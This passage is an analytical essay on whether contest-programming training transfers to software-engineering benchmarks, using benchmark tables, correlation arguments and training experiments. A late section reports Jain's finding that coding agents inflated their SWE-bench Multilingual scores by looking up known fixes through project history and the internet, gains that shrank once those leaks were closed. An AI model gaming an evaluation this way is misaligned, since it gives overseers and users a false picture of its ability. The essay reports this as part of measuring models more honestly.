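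Scaffolds also complicate the SWE-bench Verified comparison. OpenAI ran o1-preview with Agentless, an open-source scaffold that takes a model through a fixed series of steps, because it hadn't trained o1-preview to run code or edit files with tools. The paper doesn't name the scaffold for o3, and a different one could change the score substantially. In OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini, the model scores 39% with Agentless and 61% with an internal scaffold that provides tools. That 22-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from o1 to o3.

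o3 was probably also better at using tools. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) says it used reinforcement learning to teach the released version of o3 how to use tools and when to use them. The early version in the February paper already wrote and ran its own code while solving contest problems. This skill is useful for finding and fixing bugs in a large codebase, but learning to use a search tool or a terminal isn't the same as learning to reason better.

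On Codeforces, OpenAI also had o3 generate 1,162 solutions to each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose which ones to submit, which ASTRA doesn't allow. For 11 of the 73 problems o3 solved, ten solutions picked at random had less than a 50% chance of including a correct one. On one of those problems, only 6 of the 1,162 solutions were correct, yet the first submission passed. The paper doesn't make clear whether the earlier models had the same help. If they didn't, some of the 1,051-point gain from o1 to o3 came from choosing better among solutions, and we have no reason to expect that part of the gain on a test that accepts only one reply.

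ASTRA also may not be fully independent of OpenAI. Xing and colleagues thank three OpenAI employees, Ahmed El-Kishky, Nat McAleese and Chris Orsinger, for support and for discussions about methodology. El-Kishky and McAleese co-wrote OpenAI's paper, which thanks Orsinger for contributing to its data work. This doesn't mean that anyone favoured OpenAI's models. The tests are automatic, and Claude did about as well as o1. But people chose the prompts, formats and metrics, and the JSON results show that such choices can change the measured gain by several points. A replication by a group with no connection to OpenAI would be more convincing.

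### The case for OpenAI's reading

OpenAI's best evidence for transfer is the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview, because several alternative explanations don't apply to it. OpenAI had previously used Agentless to measure GPT-4o's 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so the two models had the same scaffold. o1-preview hadn't learned to use coding tools, so better tool use can't explain its gain. On ASTRA, neither model used a scaffold.

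o1-preview gained 8.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.98 on ASTRA in these conditions. The SWE-bench gain is probably too large to be noise: even if the two results are treated as independent samples of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is only about 3 points. And repairing large Python codebases has little in common with adding features to small web projects. Leaked solutions could explain the gain on SWE-bench Verified only if o1-preview had benefited from them more than GPT-4o did. They would not explain the gain on ASTRA, which came from HackerRank's private library.

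Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made a similar comparison between the two models. *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* explains that the company used a simplified version of Devin, because the commercial version relies on models with extra training on Cognition's own data. With the simplified version, Cognition could change the underlying model and keep the rest of the agent the same. It reported that o1-preview had a "striking ability to reflect and analyze" compared with GPT-4o. This is the impression of a company with early access to the model, so it shouldn't count for too much. Still, reflecting on a plan and revising it is the kind of habit that could carry over from contest problems to software projects.

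The small ASTRA gain from o1-preview to o1 might also have been larger if o1 had done more reasoning. The version of o1 that OpenAI released to developers used, on average, 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for the same request. HackerRank probably tested this version, because it published its results a month later and accessed the models through their developer interfaces. If so, o1 did at least as well as o1-preview with less than half as many reasoning tokens.

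Shorter thinking can't be the whole explanation, though. In the same announcement's results, o1 scored 24.3 points higher than o1-preview on the coding part of LiveBench, which consists of short problems, but only 7.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. The threefold difference suggests that o1 improved more on short problems, although percentage points on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable.

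Another possibility is that ASTRA has a ceiling. The mean scores of o1, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are within 0.73 points of each other, which might happen if most of the tests they failed were faulty or checked for something that the request left out. In that case even a much better model would score only slightly higher. But the three models could also have had similar weaknesses, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

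OpenAI can also point to the whole series, in which each new model had more reinforcement learning than the last and improved on every benchmark for which OpenAI reported a result. o3 had much more training than o1 and made the largest gains on both Codeforces and SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI says that while developing o3 it increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking by a further factor of ten and still saw clear improvements. A single lucky change to the training data or the scaffold would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

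This makes it quite plausible that reinforcement learning improved the models' work on software projects, but the trend doesn't show whether the improvement came from practice on contests or on codebases.

Comparing o1 with o1-ioi on project tasks would have come close to the ideal test of transfer. OpenAI made o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on difficult programming problems, which raised the Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807 before any special selection of solutions. But OpenAI doesn't mention o1-ioi when it discusses its results on ASTRA and SWE-bench Verified. The comparison might not have given a clear answer anyway, because at about two percentage points for every 100 rating points, o1-ioi would have scored less than three percentage points above o1, probably too small a difference for ASTRA to detect.

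## Comparisons across models and laboratories

OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o3 improved on both contest problems and project tasks, but researchers have to compare models from several laboratories to learn whether the two skills are correlated in general. When the models differ greatly in overall strength, those that score higher on contest problems usually score higher on project tasks too. Among models of similar strength, the correlation is much weaker, and in some comparisons it disappears.

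### What a correlation can show

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If model *i* has contest score *x*ᵢ and project score *y*ᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)²).

Pearson's correlation coefficient is 1 if the models' scores on two benchmarks lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and about 0 if a straight line does not help predict one score from the other. Spearman's coefficient uses the same calculation with ranks instead of scores.

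A high *r* doesn't require any transfer. Suppose that each model has a general capability *g*, which depends on things like its size and the amount of data it learned from, and that

contest score = *g* + *e* and project score = *g* + *f*,

where *e* and *f* are independent and each affects only one test. Contest training enters only through *e*, so by construction it does nothing for project scores. If *e* and *f* have the same variance, the correlation is still

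*r* = Var(*g*) / (Var(*g*) + Var(*e*)).

If Var(*g*) = 4 and Var(*e*) = 1, *r* is 0.8. A list that runs from small, old models to large, new ones will have a high Var(*g*). If we keep only models of about the same size and age, Var(*g*) might fall to 0.5, and *r* would then fall to 0.33 even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

A low *r* doesn't rule out transfer either. Contest training might add 5 points to a model's project score while repository training adds 20. If the laboratories that do the most repository training do the least contest training, the correlation could be zero or negative. A correlation therefore tests the stronger claim that contest skill is enough to predict which models will do well on projects.

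### Five OpenAI models from 2025

OpenAI published both scores for five reasoning models it released in 2025. Two of them, the gpt-oss models, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2719 | 68.1% |
| o3 | 2706 | 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2622 | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2516 | 60.7% |
| o3-mini | 2073 (without tools) | 49.3% |

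The correlation is 0.98, and an extra 100 rating points go with about 2.9 more percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the evidence that the two skills go together depends on o3-mini, which is far below the other four models on both tests and is the only one OpenAI rated without tools. Without o3-mini, the correlation is 0.94, which isn't statistically significant with only four models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to nearly 1.

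*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also gives ratings without tools, 2463 for gpt-oss-120b and 2230 for gpt-oss-20b. Without tools, gpt-oss-20b is 157 points above o3-mini rather than 443, but it still leads o3-mini by 11.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified.

o3-mini's project score is uncertain too. OpenAI had earlier reported 39% with Agentless and 61% with an internal scaffold. Putting those two figures into the table in place of 49.3% gives correlations of 0.99 and 0.69. The choice of scaffold for a single model can therefore turn a nearly perfect relationship into a moderate one.

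All five models also come from OpenAI, so other changes in its training could have raised both scores, as in the series from GPT-4o to o3.

### DeepSeek's table

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares six models from three laboratories:

| Model | Laboratory | Reasoning model? | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
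|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | Yes | 2061 | 48.9% |
| R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | 2029 | 49.2% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Yes | 1820 | 41.6% |
| V3 | DeepSeek | No | 1134 | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | No | 759 | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | No | 717 | 50.8% |

Here the correlation is only 0.29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest contest rating, around the 20th percentile of human contestants, and the highest project score. Its lead over R1 and o1 is less than two points, which is within the noise for 500 tasks, so it is safer to say that it matched them. It also came close to o1 on ASTRA. A model could evidently repair codebases as well as the best reasoning models of the time while doing very poorly in contests.

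The correlation rises to 0.85 without Claude, but o1-mini also fits poorly. Its rating was 686 points above V3's, yet it scored slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as V3, gained 895 rating points over V3 and 7.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. That is about 0.8 percentage points per 100 rating points, less than a third of the rate among OpenAI's five models. If contest skill were the main cause of project scores, we would expect a steadier rate.

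DeepSeek's table probably mixes results from different set-ups, since its 48.9% for o1 is exactly the figure OpenAI had published. Ratings also vary by source, with o1 at 2061 in this table but 1673 in OpenAI's February 2025 paper. Errors of this size don't explain Claude's low rating, which would still be nearly 400 points below o1-mini's even if it were doubled.

Mixing models of different sizes can create a correlation between benchmarks, as it did among the ten open-weight models that Shibaev and colleagues tested. For the seven models with 32 billion parameters, the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench is 0.01. Adding the three models with 7 billion parameters raises it to 0.42, because the small models do badly on both. Two of the larger models have nearly the same SWE-bench Verified score, 42.2% and 40.2%, but one scores 60.1% on LiveCodeBench and the other 25.2%.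 Seven of the ten models had extra training specifically for resolving issues, which makes this an unfavourable sample for finding a correlation.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, tried to predict which base model (a model before its final training to follow instructions and use tools) would become the best coding agent. For ten pairs of base and finished models, they compared the base model's scores on various short coding tests with the finished model's score on SWE-bench Verified. The best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.83, was a part of RepoBench, which asks a model to complete code using context from other files in the repository. The worst, at −0.39, was HumanEval, a set of short function-writing exercises. With ten pairs, −0.39 can't be distinguished from zero, but HumanEval was clearly no help in choosing a model. How well a short test predicts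 agent performance seems to depend heavily on what it asks the model to do.

### One general factor and a smaller one

Scores on most benchmarks rise together, including ones that have nothing to do with programming. Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to find a small number of hidden variables that could account for this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor explains 75% of the variance. Each benchmark's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, is above 0.76. In a one-factor statistical model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so even two benchmarks at that minimum would have a correlation of about 0.58. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate fairly well even if they share nothing beyond that factor.

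Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It applied principal component analysis to the data behind its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. All its listed weights were positive and fairly similar, with 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge.

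The second component had positive weights for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Claude models were at one end and OpenAI models at the other. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also weakens the correlation in DeepSeek's table, had the highest value. Its weak contest results and strong repository work therefore seem to be part of a wider pattern. However, the second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look stronger.

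Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Contest training would probably transfer to projects in the deep world but wouldn't in the contingent one, yet benchmark scores would look almost the same in both. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

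Release dates inflate these correlations. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a category adds surprisingly little to the correlation. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates tends to raise correlations, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

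Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date alone explained about half of the variation in that factor. After Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The confidence interval for this fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Subtracting the trend also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because of better training. Zhu studied benchmarks of paid work, not contests, but the same correction would be sensible before interpreting a correlation between contest and project scores across several generations of models.

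### Contest victories and private code

Contest results improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's system rose from the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics to the 98th a year later, according to The Decoder. At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest finals, it solved all 12 problems, 11 of them with GPT-5 alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten (The Decoder, 2025).

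The AtCoder World Tour Finals have an algorithm division and a heuristic division, in which contestants compete for the best result on one open-ended problem. OpenAI came second in the heuristic division in 2025 and won both divisions in July 2026, according to Understanding AI. AtCoder's contest page, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), lists the exhibition match between the finalists and OpenAI's agent and gives the point values of the five algorithm problems. These add up to 8,300, so OpenAI's score of 8,300 was the maximum. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said during the livestream that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of software that let it use more computing power during the contest.

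In the August 2026 survey *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best reported score on LiveCodeBench, 82.6%, and Claude Opus 5 had the best reported score on SWE-bench Pro, 79.2%. Developers choose which results to publish, so a model may lead on either benchmark only because a rival's score is missing.

Specific Labs tested models from both kinds of developer on the same private code. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks taken from production codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, a billing service sends every invoice without tax. Some of the service's business customers set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside provider based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. The agent has to handle all three cases, exempt certain buyers, and report each settled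 sale to the provider. The algorithm is easy, but the agent has to understand the existing code and several outside services.

Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each of eight systems eight times per task in September 2026, which makes 80 runs per system:

| Model | Scaffold | Runs solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
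| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol came last on Specific Labs' ten tasks, two months after a system built on a comparable model beat every human finalist at AtCoder. Excelling in contests was evidently not enough to do well on these tasks. However, the AtCoder system had extra computing power, and Specific Labs tested each model with a scaffold, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with a different one.

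The order of the systems is also very uncertain. The standard error of Claude Fable 5.1's score would be about 5 percentage points if all 80 runs were independent, but about 15 if a system either always or never solved a given task. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is four runs, fewer than the eight runs of a single task, so it is almost no evidence that Claude Fable 5.1 is better. The 18-run gap between first and last place is stronger evidence of a difference, but a different choice of ten tasks could shrink it considerably.

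GPT-6 Astra solved about twice as many runs as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold. The AtCoder problems couldn't have predicted this improvement, because a system of the GPT-5.6 generation had already earned full marks on them. If every leading model gets full marks, contest scores don't vary, so their correlation with project scores can't be calculated. To repeat the comparison with current models, researchers will need harder contests or a finer measure, such as the time or computing power a model uses.

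### Project benchmarks that disagree

So far, "project score" has mostly meant SWE-bench Verified, whose results OpenAI now considers unreliable. Other project benchmarks can rank models differently. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Real-SWE, but on ExpertCrowd-SWE, a set of 100 tasks by Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), it scored 46.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%.

Models can rank differently on two parts of the same benchmark. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* gives separate results for public code and private commercial code. On the public part, GPT-5 scored 23.1% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7%. On the private part, GPT-5 fell to 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 only to 17.8%. The gaps between the models are small enough that noise could explain the change of order, but both scored strikingly low on the private part. GPT-5 had solved 11 of 12 problems from the collegiate finals,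 yet it resolved only about one in seven tasks in unfamiliar company code.

The wording of the request can change the ranking too. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026; unrelated to Real-SWE) rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to resemble the short, casual requests that people send to coding agents, but kept the code and reference solutions the same. The seven models' success rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and some models changed rank. Contest problems don't test how models handle such requests, because their statements are complete.

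*EDIT-Bench* (2025) covers another everyday task, in which a user asks for a change to existing code and may highlight the relevant lines. Across 17 models, its scores correlate with SWE-bench scores at only 0.32. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be anything from slightly negative to fairly strong.

This limits what any single correlation can tell us. Suppose that, for one group of models, contest scores have a correlation of *a* with SWE-bench and SWE-bench has a correlation of *b* with EDIT-Bench. The correlation between contests and EDIT-Bench must then lie between

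*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.98, as for OpenAI's five models, and *b* = 0.32, the limits are about 0.13 and 0.50. The two figures come from different groups of models, so this example doesn't estimate the limits for any real group. But it shows that contest scores could predict SWE-bench scores almost perfectly and still explain at most a quarter of the variation in EDIT-Bench scores among the same models. A researcher who had only one of these benchmarks could therefore reach a very different conclusion about how well contest skill predicts project skill, depending on which one it was.

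## Experiments that change the training or the thinking time

An experiment can isolate the effect of contest training by adding only contest practice to one model and measuring both contest and project scores before and after. Comparing finished models can't isolate it because they also differ in other ways. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia published before-and-after results of this kind for three small models.

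Such results are rare, partly because laboratories tend to train on everything together, which makes it impossible to tell what the contest problems contributed. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), about a later Nvidia model, describes a main stage of reinforcement learning that mixes all the training environments, which helps keep the model from getting worse at one task as it improves at another. Software tasks got their own stage only because they run slowly and would have delayed the rest.

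### Nemotron-Cascade, one stage at a time

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained their models on one kind of task after another and tested them after every stage. They started from open base models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The 14B model and one 8B model always think before they answer, while a second 8B model, called "unified", can also answer directly. The researchers first trained all three to imitate worked answers, mostly from the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528. They then used reinforcement learning in five stages, on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, contest problems and software repair.

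In the contest stage, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 9,800 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The training then made each solution more or less likely in proportion to

(*r* − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards),

where *r* is the solution's own reward. If two of the eight solutions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore removed problems that a small model always solved and problems that DeepSeek-R1-0528 never solved.

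They measured contest skill with LiveCodeBench v6, which has 454 problems, and project skill with SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Verified, they used a simplified version of Agentless, which picks out the files most likely to need a change and gives them to the model. The model then writes the fix without using any tools.

The table shows the change in percentage points after each stage. Each cell gives the changes for the 8B thinking model, the 8B unified model and the 14B model, in that order.

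| Training stage | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | +10.6, +10.5, +9.2 | +3.1, +2.1, +4.3 |
| Instruction following | −1.4, −0.5, +0.4 | −0.9, +0.1, −0.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.2, +0.7, −0.3 | +0.1, +2.3, +1.3 |
| Contest problems | +2.9, +4.1, +2.4 | +0.8, +1.0, −0.1 |
| Software repair | +0.4, −0.4, −0.2 | +5.2, +5.6, +3.5 |
| All five stages | +14.7, +14.4, +11.5 | +8.3, +11.1, +8.6 |

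The contest stage of reinforcement learning raised the LiveCodeBench score by an average of 3.1 points and the SWE-bench Verified score by only 0.6. The repair stage added 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on LiveCodeBench. About half of the total gain from reinforcement learning on SWE-bench Verified came from the repair stage, a third from the preference stage and 6% from the contest stage.

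### How firm the contest result is

Each score on SWE-bench Verified is an average over four attempts at 500 tasks. The standard error from rerunning the same model is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/2,000), or about 1 point, for a score *p*, and at most about 1.5 points for the difference between two scores. None of the three changes after the contest stage is clearly different from zero. Averaging the changes over the three models reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points and gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.3 points, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Wang and colleagues attribute most small changes outside the trained subject to evaluation noise and to the choice of which saved copy of the model to keep.

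A modest effect is also roughly what one would expect, because the contest gain was modest. In the preference stage, SWE-bench Verified rose by about 0.3 points for every point on LiveCodeBench. At that rate, the 3.1-point gain from contest practice would have come with about 1 point on SWE-bench Verified, which is well inside the interval. The result is therefore consistent with both no transfer and project scores rising with contest scores at the same rate as in the preference stage.

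A bigger problem with reading it as a test of contest training in general is that the models had already imitated about 2.8 million worked solutions to short programming problems before the contest stage began. By then, the 14B model was solving 72.4% of LiveCodeBench. The stage therefore measures the effect of adding a little more contest practice to a great deal of it. If the worked solutions had taught the models something useful for repairing codebases, the benefit would already be in their starting scores. Measuring that benefit would require training a copy of the model without those solutions.

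The models had also been trained on software repair. The imitation data included 127,000 examples of fixing code, 92,000 of finding the right files and 31,000 of writing tests, and Wang and colleagues used each example three times. These examples showed the models what a fix should look like, so an unfamiliar format wasn't hiding any improvement in their reasoning. But the models may also have learned from them whatever contest training could have taught.

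Small models have other weaknesses that could hide better reasoning. The base models handled up to 32,000 tokens, and in early tests repair got much worse once the prompt passed 24,000. An intermediate 14B model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified when given exactly the files that needed changing, and 38.8% when given the four files a search ranked most likely to need changing. Contest statements are short, so practising on them does little to help a model that handles long inputs poorly. A larger model without this weakness might benefit more from the same contest practice.

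In one of the paper's side experiments, the intermediate 14B model skipped the mathematics and contest stages and went straight to repair training. That training alone raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 38.8% to 42.7% in the best of four versions with different prompt lengths. The finished 14B model, which had been through every stage, scored 43.1%. The side experiment generated half as many solutions per problem, so the comparison isn't exact, but leaving out all the reinforcement learning on mathematics and contests seems to have lowered the score very little.

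### The preference and mathematics stages

The preference stage raised both scores more than the contest stage did, although it had nothing to do with contests. A separate model with 72 billion parameters had been trained on 82,000 pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. It rated each new answer, and the training favoured answers with high ratings. Wang and colleagues removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming because they didn't trust the rating model on them. They say no code-related prompts remained, although one of their data sources covers code and the filter they describe wouldn't have caught ordinary programming questions.

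Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps with programming because it shortens the models' reasoning, which had become long and repetitive. The preference stage cut responses off at 12,000 tokens and tended to give unfinished answers low scores. The finished models were then tested with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Even without learning any new algorithms, a model that repeats itself less will reach an answer within that limit more often, whether the task is a contest problem or a bug in a Python library.

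A laboratory that did this stage well would lead on both contests and projects even if nothing transferred from contests to projects, so this stage is one way a general factor can arise.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. On average, the mathematics stage added 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, twice as much as the contest stage. But the 8B thinking model gained 2.2 points on LiveCodeBench and almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, while the 14B model lost 0.3 on LiveCodeBench and gained 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified. If mathematics training had improved reasoning that both benchmarks require, the same models should have improved on both. Wang and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps with both. They may be right, but most of the evidence on project tasks is a single gain of 2.3 points, with an error of up to 1.5.

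### From repositories to other kinds of reasoning

Transfer might also run from projects to contests, though the repair stage in Nemotron-Cascade left LiveCodeBench scores unchanged. In *SWE-RL*, Wei et al. (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 on the public history of software projects, rewarding it when its fix resembled the one the developers had written. This model did improve on five kinds of task it hadn't practised: writing functions, using libraries, reasoning about code, mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained by imitation got worse on these tasks on average.

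The two results may be compatible because the models began with different amounts of reasoning training. Llama 3 wasn't a reasoning model, so learning to think through bugs could have been its first real practice at reasoning. Wang and colleagues' models had already been trained on millions of worked solutions and gone through four stages of reinforcement learning. This difference would also explain why *daVinci-Env* reports large gains on short, easy problems while Shibaev and colleagues found almost none on harder ones. But nobody has tested the explanation directly by giving a model the same repair training before and after it learns to reason.

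### From software work to other software work

Training carries over much more clearly within software. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 5,545 practice tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases in 23 programming languages. For each task, AI agents removed a working feature from a codebase, described it, and made tests by recording what the original code did when run. After training on these tasks, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 improved on all five outside benchmarks used to test it. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a set of feature requests for real repositories, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

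The quality of the tasks mattered as well as the number. Scores rose as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,545 tasks, but training on 3,000 of these tasks worked better than training on about 8,000 that hadn't gone through the same cleaning and filtering.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports similar gains from training on 1,700 tasks written by experts for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. After training, Kimi K2.7 Code's score on DeepSWE rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take an agent hours, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. Together, the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The 4.7-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro isn't statistically significant by itself, even though that benchmark has 731 tasks and the same format as much of the training data.

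When a model trains on large tasks, its attempts at a task often all pass or all fail, and it then learns nothing from them. Contest training mostly avoids this problem. If the model passes a task with probability *q* and makes *G* attempts, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*. With eight attempts and a 10% success rate, that is 43%. Surge AI addressed the problem by giving partial credit. An attempt that passes three of 12 new tests earns 0.25, but breaking any existing test reduces the reward to zero. Ye and colleagues kept an all-or-nothing reward and made 32 attempts per task, which lowers the chance to about 3% at the same success rate.

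Neither group tested its model on contest problems. The same is true of much of the work on software agents. For example, *DeepSWE-Preview* and Qwen3-Coder were trained on software tasks, and their reported successes were on SWE-bench or similar benchmarks. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Qwen3-Coder was trained in 20,000 environments at once.

Even within software, training seems to help less when the test is less like the training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another round of repair training in which the model writes its fix without tools. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.4 points, from 41.9% to 44.3%, when it was also tested without tools. In OpenHands, where the model can search the codebase and run code, the score rose by 1 point, from 49.8% to 50.8%. A 1-point difference over four runs could be noise. But if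 changing the scaffold really does remove more than half of the gain, it would be surprising if much of the gain from contest problems carried over to codebases, which differ more from the training.

### An experiment with office work

However, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), also at Surge AI, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

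The gain is probably not due to chance. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original failed, and the overall gain of about 42 tasks implies it failed about 35 that the original solved. If the training had made no difference, a split as uneven as 77 to 35 would be very unlikely.

The trained model also ran a standard test tool in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5% before training. Its fixes added 112 lines on average instead of 416, and it spent less time rereading. Ritchie and colleagues think the office tasks taught it to keep track of a goal over many steps and to check its results. In one office task, for example, the trained model kept to a rule that the original model had noted but later broke, a mistake a model can also make with a developer's request.

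On this view, transfer depends more on how similar the work is than on how similar the subject is. Reviewing a company's software contracts has nothing to do with Django, but it involves reading many files, combining what they contain and noticing inconsistencies. A contest problem involves programming and difficult reasoning, but everything the solver needs is on one page. That would explain why 363 office tasks seem to have helped with repositories when 9,800 contest problems barely did.

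I would be wary of making too much of the comparison, because the two experiments used different models, different benchmarks and different scaffolds.

Ritchie and colleagues also trained only one model, once, and didn't train a second copy on an equal amount of software work for comparison. Before the reinforcement learning, their model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. Some of the good habits may therefore have come from Kimi K2.6, which could have learned them from software work.

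### How long a finished model thinks

Other experiments leave the training alone and change the reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before and between its actions. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, tested several models at different settings for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The benchmark was SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench that covers more programming languages. Jain ran it once in the usual way and once with the project's history and most of the internet closed off, so that agents couldn't simply look up the known fix. These are the scores with the leaks closed:

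| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.36% | 77.84% | 79.26% | 80.67% | 82.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.64% | 75.72% | 77.75% | 78.60% | 80.47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 75.22% | – | 76.06% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.20% | 74.70% | 74.40% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 73.30% | 75.20% | – |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained 7.7 points between low and maximum effort, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 7.8. Both models' scores rose with each increase in effort across five levels. Each step is small enough to be noise, but the whole pattern isn't, because by chance five scores would fall in this order only once in 120 times, and they did so for both models.

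GPT-5.5's score hardly changed. Jain doesn't list it at low or maximum effort, so the fair comparison is from medium to extra high, where both Claude models gained about 2.8 points and GPT-5.5 gained 0.2. Either of two things could explain this. GPT-5.5 may already think as much as it needs to at medium effort, or its remaining failures may be ones that more thinking can't fix, such as failing tests that check for something the issue never mentions.

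Higher effort helped less once the leaks were closed and the agents couldn't look things up. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 11.7 points from low to maximum effort in the usual set-up, but about a third of that apparent benefit disappeared with the leaks closed. GPT-5.5's gain from medium to extra high effort shrank from 2.5 points to 0.2.

Effort can also matter more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort scored below Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort, although the newer model led by 6 points at maximum effort. A comparison between laboratories that doesn't state the effort setting could therefore misrank two models.

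### When longer thinking doesn't help

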